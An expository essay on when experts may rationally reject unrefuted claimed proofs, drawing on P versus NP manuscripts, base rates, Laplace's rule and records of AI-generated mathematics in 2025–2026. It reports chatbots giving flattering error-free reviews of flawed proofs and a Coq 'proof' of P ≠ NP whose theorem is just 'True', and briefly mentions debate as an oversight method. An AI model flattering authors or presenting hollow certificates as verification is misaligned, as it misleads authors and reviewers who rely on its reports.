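# When it is rational to reject an unrefuted proof without finding its error

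## What is it to reject a proof without finding its error?

A claimed proof is a text that somebody offers as a proof, whether or not it is one. Experts in mathematics and theoretical computer science regularly reject claimed proofs of famous problems, often without finding the step that goes wrong. An undiagnosed rejection is a judgment that a claimed proof fails, made without having found that step. Typically, a manuscript that claims to settle the P versus NP problem reaches a complexity theorist, who studies how much time and memory computations need. The theorist looks at it for ten minutes and sets it aside, and the author never learns which line is false, or whether any line is.

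Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who has written a popular book about P versus NP, receives about one manuscript a month claiming to settle the problem, according to his 2025 post *P v NP Papers Galore* on the blog Computational Complexity. Seven had come in the two weeks before he wrote, and one author had sent forty-one follow-up emails. He usually tries to answer once, but most of his colleagues ignore the messages. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, asked how anyone can decide "in ten minutes or less" whether a complicated solution to a decades-old problem is worth reading, in his January 2008 blog post *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. He saw a risk that he would be remembered as the reactionary who missed a genius, or else spend his life checking cranks' proofs.

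P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. ("Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.) In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do easily, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026), but the question is still open. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Eight days before Fortnow's post, Aaronson wrote in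 *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that one was not far off.

A proof is a finite series of statements ending in the theorem, each of which is an axiom, a definition, a known result or a consequence of earlier statements. One bad step can invalidate the proof, so the most useful reply to a claimed proof is a located error, a specific step that someone has shown to be false or not to follow. Sometimes one sentence is enough to explain the error. In the comments on Fortnow's 2025 post, a reader linked to a supposed solution of P versus NP, and someone replied that its algorithm loops through the numbers from 1 to c − 1, although c is written in binary. A number with a hundred binary digits can be as large as 10³⁰, so a very short input can make the loop run 10³⁰ times, and the running time is exponential in the length of the input. Anyone who doubts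 this objection can check the loop, but a theorist who rejects a manuscript without finding its error has no specific step to show others.

### Four attitudes

The word "reject" can name four attitudes, and what would justify one of them may do nothing for another.

Declining to read a proof is a decision about how to spend time. In *On Resolving the P vs NP Problem*, a note on his homepage, Goldreich refuses to check claimed resolutions of famous open problems and advises other experts to refuse too, unless the claim comes with a clear and convincing indication of how it succeeds where many others failed. His reasons are that there are few experts and that an outsider is very unlikely to succeed. He does not call it impossible, and he expects that an outsider who had succeeded would find a way past his "wall of refusal". Some journals also limit submissions of such papers. A commenter on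 Computational Complexity (2025) quoted a rule covering three journals of the Association for Computing Machinery that bars authors, unless invited, from submitting more than one paper purporting to resolve P versus NP or related long-standing questions in any 24-month period. The rule can turn away a second paper without anyone judging whether it is correct.

Someone who withholds belief in a claim neither believes nor disbelieves it. By December 2021, ECCC, an online archive of reports on computational complexity, had posted a report whose results would have been major breakthroughs in several areas. ECCC's editor-in-chief, Goldreich (2021), told readers in *Warning* that the archive had not reached a reasonable level of confidence in the report, and that the report's claims, as written, were "extremely hard to verify (or refute)". He thought posting it had been a mistake, but he did not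 say that the results were false.

Believing that the proof fails is a stronger attitude, and it is what undiagnosed rejection strictly means. In *P vs NP Proof Claims*, Lipton (2021) wrote of the claims to have proved either P=NP or P≠NP: "They all are incorrect." He expected the same of future claims. This belief cannot rest on having found an error in each proof, because some of the proofs have not been written yet. Someone who holds it can still read the manuscripts. Lipton and Ken Regan wrote in *In Praise Of P=NP Proofs* (Lipton, 2014) that they had spent a good deal of time on such attempts, and they argued that others should also look at those that met some minimal criteria.

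The boundary between withholding belief and believing that a proof fails is blurry, since belief comes in degrees. In August 2017 Norbert Blum, a respected computer scientist, announced a proof of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, wrote that the experts' weary reaction "just means that you know the history", not that you know the error or even that there is one. Although this sounds like suspended judgment, in the same post he put the odds at 10,000 to 1 against success by a minor tweak to the techniques Blum was extending. At those odds, most people would say that he believed the proof failed.

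Rejecting a proof is also different from believing that its conclusion is false. In August 2010 Aaronson staked $200,000 against Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP. When a reader commenting on his follow-up post, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, asked whether he believed that P ≠ NP, he said yes. His bet was consistent with that belief because a true statement can have a bad proof. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

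Probabilities make the relation exact. Let S be a statement and C the claim that a given text is a correct proof of S. If C holds then S holds, so

Pr(C) ≤ Pr(S),

and nothing stops Pr(C) from being far smaller. Someone who is 97 percent sure that P ≠ NP can give the next manuscript claiming to prove it one chance in ten thousand. The implication does hold in reverse: whoever believes a statement false has to believe that every claimed proof of it fails. A theorist may even reject every manuscript so far on both sides, those for P = NP and those for P ≠ NP, while knowing that one of the two statements is true.

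### When a theorem rules the claim out

Undiagnosed rejection is easiest to defend where a theorem excludes the claim. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge trisects every angle, that is, divides it into three equal parts. The reason is algebraic. Each step with these tools amounts to solving an equation of degree one or two. Any length they produce from a unit length is therefore a root of some polynomial that has rational coefficients, does not factor over the rational numbers, and has a degree that is a power of two. To trisect an angle of 60° is to construct the length cos 20°. By the triple-angle formula, cos 60° = 4 cos³ 20° − 3 cos 20°, and since cos 60° is 1/2, the number cos 20° is a root of

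8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

This cubic has no rational root, so it does not factor over the rationals. Its degree is three, which is not a power of two, so the construction cannot exist.

Anyone who knows the theorem that no straightedge-and-compass construction trisects every angle can reject a claimed trisection without reading it. Underwood Dudley, a mathematician who has collected more than 200 of them, told a class of geometry students: "You can't because it's been proved you can't." According to the Mathematical Association of America (2009), one of the trisectors in his collection had worked for over 12,000 hours. That effort is no reason to look for the error, since the theorem implies that there is one.

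Even here the reader has to know exactly what the author claims. A ruler with two marks can trisect any angle, and a compass and unmarked straightedge can trisect some angles, including the right angle. The reader also has to know that the theorem exists. In *Frequently Questioned Answers*, the Math Doctors reprint a letter from a seventh-grade mathematics teacher who thought their own construction trisected an angle. The teacher asked whether someone had proved this impossible or whether no one had proved it possible yet.

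In 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences stopped examining attempts to square the circle, a decision whose history Jacob (2005) traces in *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy*. According to a passage by the mathematician Ernest William Hobson that Quotewise reproduces, the ban also covered trisections, duplications of the cube and perpetual-motion machines, and its purpose was to save the Academy's officials time and energy. The Academy was therefore turning trisections away unread 62 years before Wantzel, when nobody had proved whether trisection was possible. Its members were right that none would work, but they did not have Dudley's reason. They were declining to read manuscripts on an open problem, much as Goldreich does.

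A theorem can also justify rejecting a single manuscript on a problem that remains open. Aaronson spent four months proving the collision lower bound, a limit on how fast a quantum computer can find two inputs with the same output, and he recalled in 2008 that it had since let him reject papers that violated it without reading them. Gasarch used a similar shortcut in Computational Complexity's *Debunking Proofs* (2009). An author had argued that P ≠ NP from the difficulty of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point once. Gasarch replied that the whole argument also applied to Eulerian cycles, which use every connection once and which computers find quickly. The argument would therefore have shown that Eulerian cycles are hard to find, which is false, so Gasarch could reject it without identifying a faulty line.

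Blum's 2017 proof went from dismissal to a located error in a matter of days. Aaronson dismissed it on a Tuesday, going by the history and his general understanding of the techniques, before he had a specific error or a counterexample to cite. Blum had tried to extend some 1980s results about monotone circuits, which are built only from AND and OR gates, to circuits that also contain NOT gates. But Tardos had constructed a function on which the old techniques work, although small circuits with NOT gates compute it. Blum's argument, if sound, would also have applied to this function and shown that no such small circuits exist. This contradiction proved that the manuscript contained at least one mistake, without showing where. An anonymous commenter then traced the problem to Theorem 6, and several experts confirmed this to Aaronson. By about Friday the experts agreed that the proof was beyond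 repair.

### When no theorem does

For P versus NP as a whole, nobody has a theorem like Wantzel's. It is logically possible that the usual axioms of mathematics do not settle the question, but Aaronson thinks it much more likely that people have not yet been clever enough to find the proof. So a reader of a manuscript titled "P ≠ NP" probably believes its conclusion and probably thinks that a proof exists. One claimant, answering Fortnow's 2025 post, asked experts to review the work "because it just might have" solved the problem. The same is true of almost any unrefuted manuscript. A reader who sets one aside anyway has to appeal to how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to find out.

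In Aaronson's analogy, a friend in Boston blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes, then removes the blindfold and announces that you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs and cannot disprove the claim on the spot, but given what you know of cars and geography, you are more likely in Chinatown. He is similarly skeptical of a paper that reaches an enormous result with techniques that seem too weak for it. Wantzel's theorem rules out a trisector's claim entirely, but the friend's claim is only very unlikely, and how unlikely depends on what you know.

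A text message can illustrate three terms for discussing such chances. Suppose a message says that customs is holding a parcel and wants a small fee. If one in 200 such messages is genuine, then 1/200 is the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be correct. The past claims of that kind, with which one compares the new claim, form the reference class. Someone who ordered a lamp from abroad last week should compare the message with those sent to people expecting a foreign parcel, of which perhaps one in ten is genuine. Deleting a genuine message is a false dismissal, and here it would send the lamp back to the seller, so a one-in-ten chance makes it worth calling the carrier. When the chance is one in 200, most people will delete the message, and they are right to, even though they have no evidence against that particular message.

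In mathematics, a false dismissal is the rejection of a claimed proof that is correct. Lipton gives the example of Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer who in 1952 published a proof that exactly nine of the number systems called imaginary quadratic fields have unique factorization into primes. Few believed it. In 1969 the number theorist Harold Stark solved the problem, went back to Heegner's paper and found that its proof was essentially the same as his own, with some minor errors that were easy to fix. So a proof still counts as correct if it contains a slip that any competent reader could fix, and finding such a slip is no ground for rejecting the whole proof.

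The choice of reference class can reverse the verdict on a proof. In 2008 Aaronson conceded that an author's identity affects how much attention a paper gets, but he worried about elitism and confined his ten signs to what a reader can infer from the text. By November 2026 he was judging proofs by their source. OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly backed up their announcements with formal certificates, which are versions of a proof that a computer program such as Lean can check step by step. Aaronson now assumes that any proof coming directly from either company is correct, barring information to the contrary. He trusts these proofs even when he has not worked through them, just as he withheld trust from Blum's proof without working through it.

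AI systems also produce so many long arguments that a human judge has little choice but to decide without checking them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, and that only some came with a Lean certificate. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need 201 days to finish it. Lean can check a proof of this length, but only if it is written in Lean's language. In debate, a proposed method of overseeing AI, two systems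 argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, often in ordinary prose. The judge may have to rule on an argument that is too long to check and that the other system has failed to refute.

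## What does the record of past claims show about a new one?

The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept an online list of papers that try to settle P versus NP, compiled partly from links that other people sent him. *The P-versus-NP page* (Woeginger, 2016) has 116 numbered entries, the earliest from 1986 and the last from September 2016. He labelled 62 of them "Equal" and 50 "Not equal", including entry 72, which has both labels because its author argues for equality under one of the basic axioms of arithmetic and for inequality without it. Three other entries argue that the question is undecidable or that one of the answers is unprovable, and two have no label.

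Experts have accepted none of them. According to Woeginger, only one paper on the page has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, survived thorough checking and won general acceptance. In that paper, Mihalis Yannakakis showed that one way of trying to settle the question cannot work, but he did not claim to settle it himself.

P either equals NP or does not, so either all 50 arguments for inequality fail or all 62 arguments for equality do. At least 50 arguments are therefore wrong, and a reader can know this from the labels alone. Some authors have contradicted themselves. One announced equality in 1996 and 2007, then inequality in 2011.

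This shows that at least 50 of 112 arguments, or 45 percent, fail. Any higher figure depends on experts' judgments of the papers, and for most of the list the experts have not written down their reasons. About twenty entries mention a refutation, a critique or a retreat by the author. (One author retitled a "polynomial-time algorithm" as a "heuristic" ten days after first posting it.) For the other ninety or so, the page records no error. "No successes in 116" is therefore largely a count of undiagnosed rejections, and if the list contained a correct but disbelieved paper like Heegner's, the count would include it as a failure. So the record can support the experts' habit of dismissal only if one already trusts most of their past dismissals.

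### From no successes to a probability

Suppose that one does trust them. The simplest way to turn the record into a number is to assume that each claim has the same unknown chance p of being right, independently of the others. Before seeing any data, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures each value of p gets a weight proportional to that. The average of p under these weights is

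∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession for a run without successes. With n = 116 it gives 1/118, or about 0.8 percent, as the chance that the next claim is right.

One can also ask how high p could be without making the record a surprise. Solving (1 − p)¹¹⁶ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.026. If more than 2.6 percent of such claims were right, a run of 116 failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. (A handy approximation to this 95 percent upper bound is 3/n.)

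The upper bound deserves more trust than the estimate. Laplace's rule assumes that, before seeing any data, we should expect half of all claimed proofs of P versus NP to be right, and I doubt anyone has ever believed this. Suppose instead that we start out expecting one in a thousand to be right, with as much confidence as if we had already seen one success and 999 failures. The 116 new failures then lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,116. So the list is good evidence against a success rate of one in twenty, but it is too short to distinguish one in 200 from one in a million. Aaronson's odds of 10,000 to 1 against Blum's approach could not have come from this list.

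Every past attempt on an open problem must have failed, or the problem would not be open, so the lack of a success is little evidence against a new claim. A list of attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem drawn up in 1992 would have contained only failures, and Andrew Wiles announced his proof the next year. The number of failures and their similarity to the new claim matter more.

### What spoils the estimate

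The 116 entries are not independent trials. Two authors appear four times each, and several others two or three times. Someone who misunderstands what a lower bound is will probably misunderstand it again in the next paper. Counting each author or team once leaves about a hundred claimants, which slightly raises both Laplace's estimate, to about 1 percent, and the upper bound, to about 3 percent.

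The selection of papers matters more. Woeginger's list has 116 entries over thirty years, but at one manuscript a month, Fortnow alone would receive that many in less than ten. If the true number of claims over those thirty years was 1,000, the upper bound falls from 2.6 percent to 0.3 percent. Careful researchers also tend to be missing from the record, since someone who finds the error in their own proof after a week may never post it. Some entries on the list were hardly attempts. Entry 52 is an April Fool's joke by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who later wrote to say so because some readers had taken it seriously. Another is a book whose model of computation seems to allow time travel.

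The estimate also depends on the choice of reference class. A complexity theorist with a good publication record might fairly object to being grouped with the time traveller. But if a reader narrows the class to claims by established complexity theorists and finds five, all wrong, Laplace's rule gives the new claim a 1/7, or 14 percent, chance of being right, with an upper bound of 45 percent. The narrower class resembles the new claim more closely, but five cases provide almost no information about how likely it is to be right.

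Considering only published claims does not help much either. Woeginger's entries include papers from Springer proceedings, *Applied Mathematics and Computation* and the *International Journal of Operational Research*. One conference gave a certificate of merit to a paper whose main result would imply P = NP.

### What happens when an AI system makes the claims

Other kinds of claim have very different records. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marked "Open" in Thomas Bloom's online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes, and notes that people who argue that AI speeds up mathematics often present only the positive cases.

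Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language and passed 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant area, quickly ruled out some of these, and specialists examined the rest. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, the graders found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5 percent) technically correct, but only 13 (6.5 percent) answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 correct answers solved a misread or badly stated problem, which was often trivial.

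Only five of the 13 solutions seemed new. They made up 2.5 percent of the graded answers, and the team's experts thought that none of them would make a research paper by itself. For another five, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature, and for the other three it had worked out a solution that someone had already published.

The base rate for this one experiment is 31.5, 6.5 or 2.5 percent, depending on whether a success has to be valid, valid for the intended problem, or also new. The 6.5 percent figure is the relevant one for judging whether a text proves a particular conjecture, since a valid proof of something else does not help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include literature searches and the 700 include problems that somebody had already solved.

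The 200 graded answers had also passed Aletheia's own check. If every answer it rejected was wrong, then only 63 of all 700 answers, or 9 percent, were valid. A reader should therefore expect less from a raw chatbot answer than from one that has passed a check, even if the same model wrote both.

These figures go out of date quickly. First Proof, a set of ten research problems that the AI systems had not seen before, appeared in February 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia. In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model on a second set also scored 6 out of 10. On August 1, OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems, all ten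 with formal certificates. OpenAI chose which results to release, so ten out of ten is not comparable with the First Proof scores. Still, anyone who used Aletheia's 6.5 percent from December to judge an AI proof in August would have been badly misled.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October 6 release was much larger. It contained 372 results in 722 manuscripts, and OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9 percent. A reader judging one of the manuscripts instead needs to know the share of announced solutions that are correct. This share can be high even when the model fails on most problems, as long as the model or the company withholds the failures.

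Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. Complete Lean certificates existed for 42 percent, so readers had only ordinary mathematical prose for more than 200 problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for frontier research. Not counting the repaired proofs, the only failures known by then were the three withdrawals, or 0.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts.

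I would not read this as a success rate of 99.6 percent, because four days is very little time to find errors in 722 manuscripts and the number of withdrawals can only go up. Even so, nearly all of the manuscripts had held up so far, whereas no claim on Woeginger's list ever has. The two records differ this much even though a reader may find a new manuscript from the release and a new claim about P versus NP equally impenetrable.

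The sign error also shows that manuscripts from one source can fail together, much as papers by a repeat author do. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof from the release that settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method to tell whether an equation has solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so it fails if either of them is wrong. Anyone who counts the manuscripts as independent successes or failures will therefore be too confident in their estimate of the failure rate.

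### Claims written with chatbots

The claims that reach Fortnow have changed as well. In the comments on his April 2025 post on Computational Complexity, one claimant described twelve papers, more than 100,000 words, and a proof that P ≠ NP verified in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The claimant said ChatGPT had reviewed the work and flagged no logical errors. Another reader opened the Coq file and found that the main theorem was named "P_not_equal_NP" but the statement it proved was "True", which Coq accepts in one step.

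A third commenter complained that this work copied the wording of their own proof, and somebody replied that both had probably used ChatGPT. If so, the two manuscripts are not independent attempts, because their arguments came from the same source. Someone else in the thread had asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about circuits that detect cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all connected to one another. The response was an argument that detecting m different cliques takes about m times as many gates as detecting one, with the caveat that the argument is weaker when the cliques overlap heavily. This resembles a mistake Fortnow often sees people make, which is to assume that a fast algorithm would have to search through all the possibilities.

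Fortnow suggested that authors ask a reasoning model for a critical review before writing to him. This might stop some of them. But an author who asks a flattering chatbot for praise will get a favourable review whether or not the proof is correct, so readers should give little weight to an author's report that an AI found no errors.

Not every amateur with a chatbot belongs in the same class as P versus NP claimants, though. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site, who works for a customer service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. A neurosurgery resident with no specialized mathematical training, working with a language model, was the first to prove Crouzeix's conjecture, a longstanding problem about matrices. An amateur's claim to have solved an Erdős problem has a decent chance of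 being right, because "open" can mean that one mathematician searched the internet and found no solution. If the same person used the same chatbot to claim a solution to P versus NP, that claim would belong to a class with no successes.

Counting the papers cannot give the rate for this new class. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists open-problem claims from AI-assisted papers, including a disproof of a 1979 conjecture that credits five models from three companies. It treats the list as evidence of what people claim, not as a count of problems solved. The people who could check every entry have little time to spare. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that results may start to arrive faster than anyone can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If that happens, more claims will have to be judged by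 their reference class, even though a shrinking share of the past claims in that class will have been confirmed or refuted.

### Failures as evidence of difficulty

So far we have only counted the failures, but they might also be evidence that a problem is hard, which would lower the chance that anyone has solved it this year.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) estimates how long conjectures stay open. It uses conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, with the dates they were posed and resolved, updated in 2020. Because many were still unresolved, the analysis used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that can include patients who are still alive when a study ends. The share of conjectures still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, which gives an open conjecture about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved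 in any given year.

If the share of conjectures still open declines exponentially, a conjecture's chance of being solved in the next year does not depend on how long it has been open. This is surprising, because one would expect the easy problems to be solved early, leaving harder ones with a lower yearly chance. Growing mathematical knowledge may offset that effect, or the data may be too poor to show it. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures mainly if somebody solved them, and that especially hard ones may be more famous. But if the fit is roughly right, about 72 percent of conjectures would still be open after fifty-five years, so the failure to resolve P versus NP in that time is not remarkable.

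A yearly chance of resolution gives another way to estimate the base rate for single claims. Let h be the chance that somebody produces a correct proof this year and N the number of claims that will arrive. If at most one of them is correct, the average chance per claim is

h/N.

With h = 0.6 percent and only the twelve manuscripts a year that Fortnow used to receive, this comes to about 1 in 2,000. Counting the manuscripts sent to everyone else would lower it further. I find this estimate more informative than Laplace's 1 in 118 because it does not start from the idea that half of all claims are right. It does assume that P versus NP is about as hard as the typical famous conjecture, and that the correct proof would be among the manuscripts sent to Fortnow.

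Then came 2026. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. With a half-life of 117 years one would expect about 0.3 resolutions per hundred problems in six months, so the observed number is roughly a hundred times higher. If problems kept falling at this pace, the half-life would be about eleven months. (They may not, since the remaining problems could be the harder ones. Wikipedia's conjectures and the most-mentioned problems are also different sets.)

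The figure of h = 0.6 percent for a famous problem predates this change. But a higher h does not necessarily make the next manuscript more credible, because N has gone up too. Suppose h rises a hundredfold and chatbots multiply the number of claims by a thousand. The average claim is then a tenth as likely to be right as before, even though the problem is far more likely to be solved this year. It would be sensible to raise one's estimate that a claim is right a great deal if it comes from the sources that have produced the recent proofs, and hardly at all if it is an unsolicited PDF.

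### When a failure rules out a whole family

A failed attempt can be much more informative than one more failure in a count if somebody works out why the method could not have succeeded. Woeginger's first entry is an example. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart, of the University of Guelph, wrote several papers, some of them titled "P=NP", about the Hamiltonian cycle problem. He expressed it as a linear program, which is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. So if Swart's programs were correct and of polynomial size, P would equal NP.

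That last inference is fine. The proof depends on whether the inequalities describe exactly the round trips, which is very difficult to tell in a large, complicated program. A critic could have spent months looking for a false solution that the constraints allowed, and Swart could then have added another constraint and asked the critic to start again.

Yannakakis answered in 1988 by proving that every symmetric linear program for the travelling salesman problem has exponential size. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A program is symmetric if every reordering of the cities can be matched by a reordering of the variables that leaves the constraints unchanged. Swart's programs were symmetric and had polynomial size, so they could not be correct. A reader can reject another program of this kind by checking only its size and symmetry, without finding the faulty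 inequality.

Yannakakis's theorem is a better reason to reject a proof than any base rate, but it applies only to symmetric linear programs. "Complementary to Yannakakis' theorem", which Sergey Gubin published in August 2010, gave an asymmetric linear program of polynomial size for a version of the travelling salesman problem. The theorem did not cover it, so someone had to examine the paper itself, and Romeo Rizzi refuted it the following January. In 2012 Samuel Fiorini and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound without the symmetry condition, for linear programs that describe the set of tours exactly. Since then, readers have been able to reject any polynomial-size program of that kind, symmetric or not. Similar claims still appeared, and Woeginger lists a 2016 book that offers a general framework for writing hard problems as linear programs of polynomial size.

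No theorem rules out most families of bad proofs, but they follow familiar patterns. Fortnow sorts the manuscripts he receives by these patterns. Some argue that any fast algorithm would have to search a huge space of solutions. This assumes something about how the algorithm works, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to cover every possible algorithm. Woeginger's list has clear cases, such as a 2013 paper claiming that exhaustive search is the most effective method for the travelling salesman problem. Other manuscripts treat the question as one of physics or philosophy. Recognizing these patterns takes some reading, but much less than finding the faulty line.

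The rest of Fortnow's manuscripts present an algorithm that works on a small example. He would usually ask their authors to solve problems from a competition for satisfiability programs, factor one of the large numbers in the RSA challenge, or mine some bitcoin. This is a good test of a method that is claimed to be practical, but it is less fair to someone who claims only that their algorithm runs in polynomial time. One algorithm on Woeginger's list takes on the order of n¹³ steps, or around 10²⁶ for an input of size 100, so it would fail Fortnow's test even if it were correct.

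### Human failures and a new kind of solver

A century of failed attempts by mathematicians seems like strong evidence that a problem is hard for mathematicians, but it may not be hard for a different kind of solver. Perhaps any proof is extremely long or deep. Or perhaps a proof exists that combines tools from two distant fields, and nobody who tried knew both. The human failures are about equally likely in either case, so we can learn little from them about which is true. A solver that has read nearly everything and can try thousands of combinations will not find a proof soon in the first case, but may well succeed in the second.

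Human attempts also resemble one another, because mathematicians learn from the same books and from each other. Roman Sauer, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), repeated the common saying that every mathematician has only a few tricks. One of Sauer's, which had been available to everyone, is to replace a certain kind of space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies long-run averages. Sauer was stunned to find this trick, and two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. Another contributor, Tim Santens, had regarded one result in the release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis), as "complete science fiction". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

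In other cases the proof looks very different from what people had been trying. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, quotes in his October post, she described the central construction as a bizarre new code, neither of the standard ones, and still thought a more natural proof might exist. Experts can also be wrong about the answer. The release settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts had expected.

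I think human failures to solve a problem are still some evidence about whether an AI system can solve it. Epoch AI asks contributors to *FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems for testing AI, to estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried each problem. The answers range from 2–4 to 50–100. These estimates are a reasonable guide to difficulty for people, and in 2025 they might have been one for AI systems too, since Aletheia's successes came from problems that were more obscure than difficult. By October 2026 they were a much poorer guide for AI systems. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model tried and did not solve are probably better evidence about what that model can do than a hundred years of human attempts on the same problems.

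Theorems still apply in full to the new solvers. If a future model produces a polynomial-size linear program that supposedly describes the travelling salesman's tours exactly, a reader can reject it for the same reason as Swart's, however good the model's record is.

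## How much does it count that nobody has found an error?

A reader who has settled on a base rate for a claimed proof often then learns that people have looked for an error and found none. How much this should raise the reader's confidence depends on the detection probability, the chance that a given search finds an error if there is one.

Call the prior chance that the proof is right p, and the detection probability d. A search can come up empty in two ways. The proof may be right, which has probability p, and then there is nothing to find. Or it may be wrong and the search misses the error, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). After a fruitless search, the chance that the proof is right is the first probability as a share of the two together:

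p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 claimed proofs are right, which is roughly the figure that Laplace's rule gave for P versus NP. A search that finds the error in nine of every ten wrong proofs leaves 990 of the 9,900 wrong ones unrefuted. The 100 right proofs are also unrefuted, so about 9 percent of the 1,090 unrefuted proofs are right. Other values of p and d give the following chances.

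| Chance before the search | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

If a proof has a 1 percent chance of being correct before it is checked, and a search that would catch 99 percent of wrong proofs finds no error, its chance of being correct rises to only about 50 percent. So the fact that nobody has refuted a proof means little until one knows who looked for errors and how well they looked.

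A search that finds no error multiplies the odds that the proof is right by 1/(1 − d), where d is the probability that the search would have found an error if there were one. A search with a detection probability of 90 percent therefore makes the odds ten times better, whatever they were before. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) puts Fermat's claimed proof of his Last Theorem among the proofs that are probably wrong but that nobody can check, since the text does not exist. Here d is zero, so more than three centuries without a refutation have not changed the odds that the proof is right.

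(The formula assumes that nobody "finds" an error in a correct proof. Readers do sometimes raise mistaken objections, but the author can usually answer them.)

Nobody measures d for ordinary mathematical papers, and it is probably lower than outsiders think. *Desperately seeking mathematical truth* (2008) reports that some referees check proofs line by line and many do not. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said that they judge a paper's importance first, and that checking its correctness takes longer and is never a guarantee. A paper that has passed peer review may therefore have had a search that would find an error 90 percent of the time, or hardly any search at all.

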